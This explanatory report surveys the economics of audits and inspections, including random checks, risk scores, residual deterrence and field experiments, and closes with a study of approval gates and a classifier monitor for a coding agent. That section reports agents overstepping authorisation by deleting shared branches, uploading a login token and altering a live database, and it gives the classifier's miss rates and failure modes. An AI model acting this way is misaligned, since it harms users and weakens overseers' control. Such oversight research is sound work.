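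Concentration works only if people know which group they are in and can't easily leave it. Few taxpayers would change their surname to avoid an audit, but drivers will take an unpatrolled road if the detour is short. Concentration also depends on a fixed budget. If an overseer could buy unlimited checks at a constant price, any rate of checking worth paying for in one group would be worth paying for in all of them. Lando and Shavell therefore see concentration mainly as a way to cope with a shortage, such as when a police force is still training new officers.

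Openly checking only one group is also unfair. Auditing only people whose names begin with A to M leaves the other half of the population free to cheat, and inspecting factories this way would leave people living near the unchecked ones unprotected. Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that the Belgian police rotated their announcements around the network to share the burden.

### Announced and secret checks

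Concentrating checks in one place but keeping the location secret has the same effect as spreading them evenly. Suppose one patrol car watches one mile of a ten-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know which mile is watched, they expect to pay $10 for each mile of speeding. Drivers who gain $5 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, but those who gain $20 a mile won't slow down at all. For the second group, the police would do better to announce the location and so prevent speeding on at least that mile.

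*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this reasoning to school exams. Pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam will cover, because a small chance that a topic will come up would not persuade them to study it. Pupils who learn easily may study the whole syllabus if the questions stay secret.

Eeckhout and colleagues object that Lazear considers only schemes with no checks outside the announced part of the syllabus or road. A slight risk is enough to deter some people, so a low rate of checking there can be better than none.

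### Should the riskiest people come first?

The cases so far involve an overseer who cannot tell likely offenders from anyone else. When the overseer can, checking the riskiest people first may not be the best choice, because they may also be the hardest to deter.

*Optimal Audit Policy and Heterogenous Agents* (Ratto and Vergé, 2002) compares people who can cheat without effort or expense with people for whom setting up the fraud takes some. Someone falsely claiming a British jobseeker's benefit has to keep visiting a job centre, while someone falsely claiming income support does not. People who find cheating harder can be deterred with a lower rate of checking, so an overseer with a moderate budget should deter them first and spend what is left on the others. If the overseer can't tell individuals apart and knows only that one group contains more people who can cheat easily, it may have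 to start with the less risky group, because more of that group's members can be deterred. With a larger budget, it should check the riskier group at the higher rate.

Ratto and Vergé recommend checking both types equally when the budget is very small. This seems to contradict Lando and Shavell, but the two models give offenders different choices. In Lando and Shavell's model, taxpayers steal $100 or nothing, so a few scattered checks don't deter them. In Ratto and Vergé's model, offenders also choose how much to steal, and those who face almost no risk steal an enormous amount. The first few checks on each type therefore reduce theft the most, so the overseer should not leave either type unchecked.

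### Which reports to verify

Overseers usually have a report to check, such as a tax return or an insurance claim, and some reports are more tempting to falsify than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements between people whose income others can observe only by paying to verify it.

Suppose an investor funds a firm that will earn either 100 or 20, with equal probability. The firm must pay the investor 60, or everything it has if it earns less. Verifying its earnings costs 10. The investor never needs to verify a report of 100, because no firm would claim to have earned more than it did. But if the investor always believed a report of 20, every firm would report 20. Verifying every report of 20 keeps firms honest and costs 5 on average. The result is essentially a loan in which the lender investigates only borrowers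 who fail to repay in full. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, a set of lecture notes, lists Townsend's model among those in which debt is the best response to costly verification.

The investor doesn't need to verify every low report. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, credit a 1989 paper by Mookherjee and Png with showing that random audits do better than audits that follow a fixed rule. Suppose a firm caught lying loses everything. After earning 100, an honest firm pays 60 and keeps 40, while a liar pays 20 and keeps 80 unless the investor verifies its report. If the investor verifies half of the low reports, a liar keeps 40 on average, the same as an honest firm. Verifying slightly more than half is therefore enough to deter lying, and the average cost falls from 5 to about 2.5.

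The saving depends on the penalty. If the investor could take only the original 60 from a firm caught lying, that firm would still keep 40, as much as an honest one, and only guaranteed verification would remove the temptation to lie. The saving also depends on the investor's commitment to keep checking even though the checks no longer find any lies.

Insurers sometimes choose which claims to audit by size. *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers' Profitability* (Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2016) models an insurer that audits claims within a certain range of amounts and tolerates some fraud. The scheme works only if claimants don't know the limits of the range, because anyone who knew them could inflate a claim and keep it outside the range. An insurer that audits at random can publish its audit rate without helping claimants avoid an audit.

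### Using a risk score

In practice, insurers tend to investigate every claim with certain warning signs, or red flags, and pay the others, rather than choosing claims to audit at random. Dionne and colleagues reconcile this with the theory of random audits. In their model, the insurer ranks combinations of flags by likelihood ratio, then audits every claim above a threshold and none below it. The rule isn't random for the insurer, but a fraudster who can't foresee which flags a claim will raise can't be sure whether it will be audited.

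The hard part is where to draw the line. At the insurer they studied, an average claim cost €1,284 and an audit €280, so an audit pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above 22 per cent. Audits also deter other frauds, however, which justifies a lower line. The symbols are as follows:

- q is the chance that the claim is fraudulent.
- c is the cost of an audit, and t is the amount of the claim.
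- K is what a fraudulent claim costs the insurer on average, whether the insurer audits it or pays it.
- e is the percentage by which fraud falls when the insurer audits one more percentage point of the fraudulent claims.

The model implies that the insurer should audit a claim when

q > c / (t + eK)

If the insurer audits 67 per cent of fraudulent claims, K is about €611. If e is 1, a figure invented for illustration, the line falls from 22 to 15 per cent. Audits of claims between those two lines lose money individually but save money overall. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an investigation unit should not be a profit centre, because a profit centre would stop doing these audits. A flat bonus for each fraud caught would also be a mistake, because it would draw investigators to the groups where audits succeed most often.

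Dionne and colleagues fitted the model to car insurance claims and found 13 useful flags, which can occur in 8,192 combinations. The best policy audited about 9 per cent of claims. The table compares this policy with auditing the same number of claims at random, given that 8 per cent of claims were fraudulent.

| | Random audits | Audits by score |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims audited | 9% | 67% |
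| Honest claims audited | 9% | 4% |
| Audits that find fraud | 8% | 58% |

A random audit would recover about €103 on average and cost €280. The scored audits would save €21 million on 500,000 claims compared with no audits, which is 41 per cent of the cost of fraud. These figures leave out deterrence, which would make the audits more valuable. They also treat every audit as correct and count suspected fraud as actual fraud, so the true success rate could be lower.

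A score loses its value if fraudsters learn to avoid the flags. Suppose a flag appears on 30 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of honest ones. If two thirds of the fraudsters who would have raised the flag hide it, it becomes equally common on both kinds of claim and no longer helps to tell them apart. If fewer hide it, the flag still points to fraud, and if more do, a claim with the flag is more likely to be honest than one without it.

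The overseer also needs a way to find frauds that show none of the known warning signs. Ratto and Vergé describe how the US tax authority calculated its risk score from intensive audits of a random sample of returns. An overseer that audits only high-scoring cases learns nothing about the rest, so keeping some audits random is worthwhile even when the score works well.

### Fixed dates or surprise visits

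Suppose a restaurant owner saves $100 a month by neglecting the kitchen, and needs a month to clean it up. If the inspector comes every December, the owner can neglect the kitchen for 11 months and clean it before the inspection, however large the fine. If the inspector instead has a one-in-twelve chance of coming each month, the average number of inspections is the same, but any fine above $1,200 makes neglect unprofitable in every month.

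Random inspections are less suitable when the inspector also wants information. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose hidden effort improves the quality of its product for some time. The firm cares about its reputation, and inspections reveal its quality. Random inspections, equally likely at any moment, are best for motivating effort because the firm always has a reason to keep quality up. Inspections at regular intervals are best for keeping the public informed, since random ones sometimes come in quick succession, when little can have changed, and sometimes leave long gaps. An inspector with both aims may need to combine random and regular inspections.

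This result depends on quality changing slowly. If the owner could clean the kitchen in an hour and let it get dirty again the next day, an inspection would reveal little about the following week, and regular visits would lose most of their advantage.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study an agent working on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The principal inspects occasionally and fires an agent caught shirking. Regular inspections are best if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Roughly, an agent who is neglecting safety has little reason to fear an inspection six months away, because the project may well have broken down by then, so there must always be some chance of an inspection soon. An agent who is merely slow will probably still be on the project when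 a distant inspection comes, so the prospect of it still deters shirking.

Most misconduct studied in the economics of enforcement resembles the breakdown case, because overseers are usually trying to prevent harm rather than speed up success. This favours random timing, provided the overseer keeps to it, as both models assume.

### Deterrence that outlasts a crackdown

Some criminologists recommend concentrating checks in a publicised crackdown and then quietly reducing policing, so that offenders overestimate the risk for a while. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that this relies on people being systematically wrong, and one advocate of the approach warns that it would stop fooling offenders if used too often.

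*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2019) explains the same pattern without assuming that anyone is fooled. Starting to enforce a rule costs the overseer something, and offenders learn that enforcement is under way when they hear of a conviction. They then stop offending for a time, because an overseer that has recently paid to start is probably still enforcing. As months pass without a conviction, they become less sure of this and gradually resume.

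Suppose a crackdown checks 40 per cent of acts, and people offend only if they think the rate is below 10 per cent. Each month afterwards, there is a one-in-four chance that the overseer quietly stops checking. The rate people expect falls from 40 per cent to 30, 22.5, 16.9 and then 12.7 per cent, so the crackdown deters them for four months after they last knew it was running. In the fifth month the expected rate drops below 10 per cent. If the overseer could stop and restart at no cost, a past conviction would be poor evidence that it was still checking, and this reason for lasting deterrence would disappear.

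Deterrence can also last after enforcement is cut back, because each offender is more likely to be punished when there are few of them. Suppose an overseer can punish 10 people a month in a group of 100, and people stop offending if the risk of punishment exceeds 20 per cent. When everyone offends, the risk is 10 per cent and they carry on. When nobody else offends, a lone offender is certain to be punished, so nobody starts. If the overseer could temporarily punish 21 people a month, the risk would rise to 21 per cent and the group would stop offending. The overseer could then return to 10 and use the extra capacity on another group. This works only if offenders are easy to find and the limit is on how many can be punished. Where a rare offender is hard to find, the risk does not rise as offences fall.

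### Checking past violators more

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) asks why many firms obey environmental rules even though regulators rarely inspect them and fines are small. One reason may be that regulators treat firms differently depending on each firm's record.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 a month and the largest possible fine is 20. The regulator puts firms into two groups. Each month it checks 5 per cent of the ordinary group and moves any violators to a strict group without fining them. It checks 15 per cent of the strict group, fines violators 20 and moves compliant firms back to the ordinary group.

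A firm that always violates ends up in the strict group permanently and pays an average of 3 a month in fines. A firm that violates in the ordinary group but complies in the strict one spends a quarter of its time in the strict group, so compliance costs it an average of 2.5 a month. This is cheaper than always violating or always complying, which costs 10 a month. Firms in the strict group therefore spend 10 on compliance to avoid an expected fine of 3, because complying lets them return to the ordinary group.

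The regulator checks 7.5 per cent of all firms each month. It could use the same number of checks in other ways:

| How the regulator uses its checks | Firms complying at any time |
|---|---|
| Same rate for every firm | 0 |
| 50% of one fixed group, none elsewhere | 15% |
| More checks on past violators | 25% |

The scheme gets more compliance from the same budget, but three quarters of firms still violate the rule at any one time. In this example, firms want to leave the strict group because they can then violate the rule again.

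The scheme also works only if firms care about the future. In the example, a firm would stop complying if it discounted next month's costs by more than about 1.4 per cent relative to this month's. The scheme fails against a firm that can close and reopen under a new name, or an account holder who can open another account. False alarms also do more damage, because one can move an honest agent into the strict group for a long time.

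### Allocating review of delegated AI work

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a theory for dividing scarce review when AI systems pass work to one another. Its main theorem concerns yes-or-no tasks on which a system makes mistakes at a fixed rate. An overseer reviews each task with the same probability, B, and records which ones it reviewed. Review lowers the error rate from ε₀ to ε₁. Azevedo proves that the most information the arrangement can reliably transmit, in bits per task, is

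(1 − B)[1 − H(ε₀)] + B[1 − H(ε₁)]

where H(ε) measures the uncertainty that an error rate of ε leaves. It is 0 if there are no errors and 1 if an answer is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, review catches 70 per cent of its errors and the overseer can review 30 per cent of tasks. The limit is then about 0.4 bits per task. Only at rates below this limit can errors be made as rare as desired, by spreading each message redundantly over enough tasks. Most delegated work has no such redundancy, so the average error rate is more informative. In this example, 15.8 per cent of the answers would still be wrong.

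The theorem treats all tasks alike, so it does not help decide which to review. Azevedo derives a separate rule for how much of each kind of work to delegate under oversight. If s is the system's success rate on that kind of work, the amount should be proportional to s√(s(1 − s)), up to a ceiling. This is highest when s is 75 per cent. Work on which the system succeeds 95 per cent of the time gets only about two thirds as much, which few managers would accept. The peak results from Azevedo's choice of cost function, so it is not evidence about where review works best. In that function, the cost rises with the square of the amount delegated and is higher for very reliable systems.

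If a system is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors in what they review, they must review about 85 per cent of its output to raise accuracy to 80 per cent. The overseer should keep a record of how the system performs before correction. A system that is right two thirds of the time will look 90 per cent reliable after correction if reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, and an overseer who relaxed the reviews because of that figure would let more errors through.

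Azevedo assumes that error rates don't depend on how likely a check is. Under this assumption, announcing checks, making them a surprise or keeping track of past violations doesn't change behaviour, so an overseer's best policy is to review the work where each review prevents the most harm. The theory doesn't cover an AI system that behaves differently when a check is likely.

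## What happened when real overseers checked more?

The deterrence models assume that people and firms behave better when a check becomes more likely. Ordinary inspection records are a poor test of this because inspectors go more often to places where they expect misconduct. Heavily inspected places can therefore have more misconduct than others even if inspections reduce it. The most useful studies choose at random who faces more checks, and measure misconduct separately from those checks.

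### Auditing village roads

In 2003 the Indonesian government was using a World Bank loan to pay for thousands of small village projects. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. If it chose to build a road, an elected team of villagers bought the stone, hired the labourers and did the work. A dishonest team could bill for stone that never arrived, or for the wages of neighbours who had worked for nothing. The government's audit agency examined about 4 per cent of projects.

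*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages that were about to build roads. A random draw selected 283 of them to be audited with certainty. The villages learned of this after they had won their funding but before construction began, so the news could not affect the road's design or budget. Auditors soon visited one village in each selected subdistrict to show the others that the threat was real.

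Olken used a separate team of engineers, rather than these auditors, to measure theft. The engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Missing expenditure is the gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's own accounts. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off lorries, so Olken also built four short test roads, where nobody stole anything, to measure normal losses.

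| | 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Missing from the road and attached works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |

The first difference, 8.5 percentage points, is only moderately strong evidence, because chance alone would produce one this large about 6 per cent of the time. The second is stronger evidence, because the equivalent figure is about 3 per cent. Comparing only similar groups of villages reduces the estimated effect on roads to 4.8 points, but most versions of the analysis give about eight. Olken settles on about eight points, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent.

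The improvement seems to come from deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already received an early visit did no better than those still waiting for one. The threat of an audit had not simply led villages to choose more skilled builders, because that should also have improved the cheap aspects of the work, such as the shape of the rocks, and those did not improve.

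### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Even a guaranteed audit may not lead to a penalty. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure. Half of the villages had kept their daily expenditure ledger incorrectly, 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17 per cent lacked some receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anybody stole the cement.

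The auditors could tell to some extent where money was disappearing, but they could rarely prove who had taken it. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less missing expenditure, according to the separate engineers, so the auditors were not simply incompetent or corrupt.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one audit in ten produces usable proof and half of the proven cases lead to punishment. Raising the audit rate from 4 to 100 per cent then raises a thief's chance of punishment from 0.2 to 5 per cent. That is a 25-fold increase, but a 5 per cent chance of a modest penalty may not outweigh the money a thief could steal.

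Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they had more to fear from the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings, and from the next election. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, the estimates imply that an audit that was sure to happen would reduce missing expenditure to about 6 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the main result because election dates were not randomly assigned, but it fits the models, since these heads had the most to lose from exposure.

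Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but not the list of people who got jobs. About 30 per cent of households had someone in paid work on the project. When an audit was certain, that chance rose by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 points for relatives of the project's head. An innocent explanation is that officials who feared an audit hired people they trusted to work hard. Olken thinks nepotism is more likely, partly because villagers with many other social connections did not gain jobs in the same way, but he does not regard the question as settled. If it was nepotism, the fall in missing expenditure overstates the fall in corruption.

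### Asking the villagers to check

The villages also held meetings at which the building team had to explain how it had spent the money. To test whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' job, Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations to these meetings in some villages, which raised attendance by about 40 per cent. Other villages received anonymous comment forms with their invitations.

Neither measure had much effect on average. Missing expenditure fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points, but wages were only about a fifth of the cost of a road, and the invitations had no effect on missing materials. A labourer who attends a meeting can recover his own pay, while the benefit of checking the materials is shared with the whole village.

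The comment forms reduced missing expenditure by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools distributed them, although not every estimate is statistically significant. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them, and the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who already supported the project.

### Were the extra audits worth the money?

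Olken compares the costs and benefits of a certain audit with those of the usual 4 per cent chance. The figures are averages per village:

| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Cost of the audit, including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes | −$500 |
| Money that corrupt officials no longer receive | −$468 |
| Longer-lasting roads, higher wages and other changes in spending | +$1,213 |
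| Total | +$245 |

Theft here also destroys value, because a road with too little stone wears out sooner. Each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost benefits from the road. The second row counts the officials' lost takings as a cost to society, following Becker's method. If that row is removed, in line with Stigler's objection, the net benefit rises to $713, so the dispute about offenders' gains doesn't affect the decision in this case.

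The comparison covers only two audit rates, so it can't identify the best one. Costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of audits, but a lower audit rate may achieve most of the benefit. If auditing half the villages achieved 80 per cent of the improvement at half the cost, the net benefit would be about $346 per village, more than from auditing every village. Olken raises this possibility and suggests that a rate of 50 or even 25 per cent might have been enough.

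The remaining missing money was not necessarily worth accepting. Better record-keeping or heavier penalties might have reduced it cheaply, and the experiment tested neither.

### Some people respond and others don't

An average can hide large differences between people. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied these differences in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, at a company whose staff telephoned people to ask for donations. Staff could earn more by recording pledges that nobody had made, so the company phoned back some of the supposed donors. In the experiment, the company varied how much of this cheating it visibly caught and used additional callbacks to measure how much actually occurred.

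Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they gain more than they lose by it. Nagin and colleagues found that a significant fraction of the staff at one company behaved this way, cheating more when the company appeared to be checking less. But a substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring at all. The difference was related to how employees felt the company treated them in general.

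Checking people who would have been honest anyway deters no one, although the overseer may not know who they are. As monitoring increases, there are fewer people left whom another check would deter. Olken cites the call-centre study as substantial evidence of these diminishing returns. This evidence supports the assumption that preventing the last few offences costs more than preventing the first few, but it doesn't show whether the cost rises without limit.

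### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Extra checks achieved much less in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The environmental regulator there had too few staff to inspect plants as often as the rules required. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the regulator to roughly double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra inspections were also assigned at random, rather than by the regulator's judgement.

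Compliance and the amount of pollution avoided rose only slightly. The researchers' summary, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* (Microeconomic Insights), explains that the plants that responded would otherwise have been just above the legal limit. These plants have little to clean up, so even a weak threat may make them comply.

A hypothetical example shows why this does little to reduce air pollution. Suppose the limit is 100 units, five plants emit 105 each and a sixth emits 600. If the five cut their emissions to 99, the number of violators falls from six to one, but total pollution falls by less than 3 per cent. A residual rate that counts violators can therefore fall sharply while the harm hardly changes.

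Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections had little effect because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The extra inspections, which were random, found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

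The threefold advantage comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less direct evidence than the experiment's own results, but it is still a good reason not to treat every inspection as equally valuable. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would lower emissions.

### Tax that is hard to evade

Denmark is almost the opposite case, in which most people comply even though audits are uncommon. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

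The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but did not affect income that third parties had reported.

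The evidence therefore suggests fairly clearly that many Danes are unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on their wages, since a taxpayer who is honest about wages may still hide other earnings. The employer's report checks every wage payment and supplies the proof that the Indonesian auditors usually lacked, so nobody needs to visit the taxpayer to find a discrepancy.

This check depends on a third party that has its own records and little reason to lie, so an employer and a worker who agree on cash wages can defeat it. Still, the contrast with the village roads suggests that an overseer with a high residual rate should ask whether better records would help more than another round of audits.

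### Measuring what nobody caught

These studies could measure the misconduct that remained because researchers looked for it even where overseers had no particular suspicion. Most overseers know only about the cases they catch, and that number can rise either because misconduct has increased or because inspectors have become better at finding it.

The success rate of targeted audits is misleading in another way. Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns and considers 10,000 of them risky. It audits a random 1,000 from each group:

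| | Risky returns | Other returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in the group | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Returns audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False returns found | 300 | 20 |
| Estimated false returns in the group | 3,000 | 1,800 |

The correct way to estimate the number of false returns is to scale the results for each group up to its full size and add them. This gives 4,800 false returns, or 4.8 per cent of the total, and more than a third of them are among returns that nobody suspected. Dividing all 320 discoveries by all 2,000 audits gives 16 per cent, which is too high because the office audited a much larger share of the risky returns. If the office had looked only at risky returns, it might have concluded that 30 per cent of all returns were false.

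Even random audits count only the misconduct that auditors recognise. If auditors detect half of the false returns they examine, the true rate in the example is 9.6 per cent. Random audits also require many checks to find each case when misconduct is rare. If one act in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect audit of 1,000 random acts will find one case on average, and more than a third of such audits will find none.

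The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to help estimate the tax gap, which is the tax that people and firms owe but don't pay voluntarily and on time. For the 2022 tax year it projected a gap of $696 billion, or about 15 per cent of the tax due. It expected to recover $90 billion of this through late payments and enforcement, leaving $606 billion unpaid. About $539 billion of the $696 billion came from returns that understated the tax owed. Most of the rest was correctly declared but not paid on time, and the remainder was owed by people who didn't file a return on time.

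For individual income tax, the IRS thoroughly audits a random sample of returns, scales the results up to the population, and adds an estimate of what the auditors missed. One way to estimate this is to compare auditors who examine similar returns. If some consistently find more hidden income, the others have probably missed some. The comparison reveals little about income that no auditor can find, such as money in a well-concealed foreign account.

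The 2022 figure is a projection that relies heavily on audits of earlier returns, so it would not show a recent change in taxpayers' honesty. The pattern of misreporting matches the Danish one. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that people misreported about 1 per cent of wage income, which employers report and withhold tax from, and 55 per cent of income that is subject to little or no reporting by others.

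### What honest people give up

None of these measurements includes harmless activity that checks discourage. Airport security is an unusually clear example. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress required American airports to screen all checked bags for explosives. Airports introduced the screening at different times, so in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon could compare passenger numbers at airports with and without the screening.

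One study found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 9 per cent on flights from the 50 busiest airports. The government also took over passenger screening from private firms, but this had little effect on demand. Airports introduced baggage screening at different times, which helps to separate its effect from the general fear of flying that affected every airport after the September 11 attacks.

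Few of the missing passengers can have been terrorists, and most had not experienced a false alarm. They stayed away because the check took time and trouble, a burden that a low false-alarm rate would not have revealed. They were presumably the people who valued flying least, so a 6 per cent fall in passengers probably cost society less than 6 per cent of the value of air travel. But some of them probably drove instead, and driving is more dangerous per mile, both for them and for other people on the road.

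The study estimates only the cost of screening. A full comparison would also need the number of bombings that screening prevented, which passenger figures can't provide.

### When control reduces effort

Monitoring can also annoy people enough to make them less helpful. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift, such as 10 points, or leave the agent free to decide.

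Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum gift. The average gift was 17.5 points with a minimum of 10 and 23 points without one. Purely selfish agents would have given exactly 10 with the minimum and nothing without it, so a principal dealing with them should always impose it. Many agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings depended on how high the minimum was, since a high one secures a reasonable gift even from a resentful agent.

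The effect looks weaker in later work. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium versions of the game four times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control makes some people give less, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from forcing selfish people to give something, unlike in the original study.

Resentment may also appear in behaviour that the overseer isn't checking. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of some students' work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but whatever the penalty, it made the students substantially less punctual, which wasn't being checked.

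These results matter most where the overseer depends on people doing more than it can require. A manager who wants staff to solve problems nobody has anticipated may lose a great deal by setting minimum standards and enforcing them closely, whereas an inspector who wants a factory to stay below a legal limit gains little from the owner's goodwill.

### What this means for the deterrence models

The evidence solidly supports the central assumption that misconduct falls when people expect more checks. Village officials stole less even before the final audits took place, Danish taxpayers declared more after receiving a letter, and some call-centre staff cheated more when monitoring seemed to weaken. The Indonesian agency took care to make its threat believable, as the theory of commitment recommends.

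Treating the number of checks as the probability of a penalty is a weaker assumption. In Java, a check often produced suspicion without proof. In Gujarat, doubling the number of checks did little because the extra checks were less likely to reach the worst offenders. In the models, p should therefore stand for the probability that an offender is penalised, which an overseer may be able to raise without making more checks.

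The models also tend to include only one act, which a person either commits or doesn't. In practice, people can switch to another, such as hiring relatives instead of inflating an invoice, or arriving late instead of working carelessly. If they do, an overseer who measures only the checked act will overestimate the benefit of checking.

Only some people behave like the "rational cheater". This doesn't overturn the models, which require only that enough people respond to incentives, but their predictions depend on the mix of people in each setting. A rate of checking that works among taxpayers may be wasteful in an office of conscientious staff, and could even make them less conscientious.

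## What do approval gates on AI agents cost, and what do they let through?

People who use AI agents face the same choices as a tax office or a factory inspector, but far more often. A coding agent is an AI system that programs on a user's computer by reading and changing files and running commands. A few of these actions could delete a database or publish a password, and some of that damage can't be undone. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful case because Anthropic has published error rates for its approval gate and outsiders have tested it.

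### Asking a person every time

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists the kind of incident this gate should prevent. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agent was doing the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorised.

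Users accepted 93 per cent of the requests, and 97 per cent by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. But someone who almost never finds anything wrong has little reason to keep reading closely.

Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the approval system or told it not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the system already bypassed. A strict gate can therefore let through more harm than a lenient one if it annoys people so much that they turn it off.

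### Handing approval to a classifier

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions, including commands, go to the classifier.

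The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second examines the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
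|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks let through (misses) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any that the first stage let through. It was therefore bound to reduce false alarms and increase misses. It releases 81 of every 1,000 harmless actions and about 104 of every 1,000 overeager ones.

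Under the threshold rule for weighing misses against false alarms, whether this is a good trade depends on the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the limit is about 7,800. Anthropic's tests used separate samples of harmless and harmful actions, so they don't measure the base rate.

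A single false alarm does little harm in this design, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. But Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore makes long unattended work possible, but it also lets through more actions that should be blocked.

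The 17 per cent is rough because it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewording outweighed its benefits.

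The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not use them to argue for approval. It also tried removing the user's messages, which produced the fewest misses of any version but made the classifier block actions that users had plainly asked for.

### People against the classifier

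Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was better for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who read every request carefully. The August comparison was meant to measure how carefully people read them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with a coding agent in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

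The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

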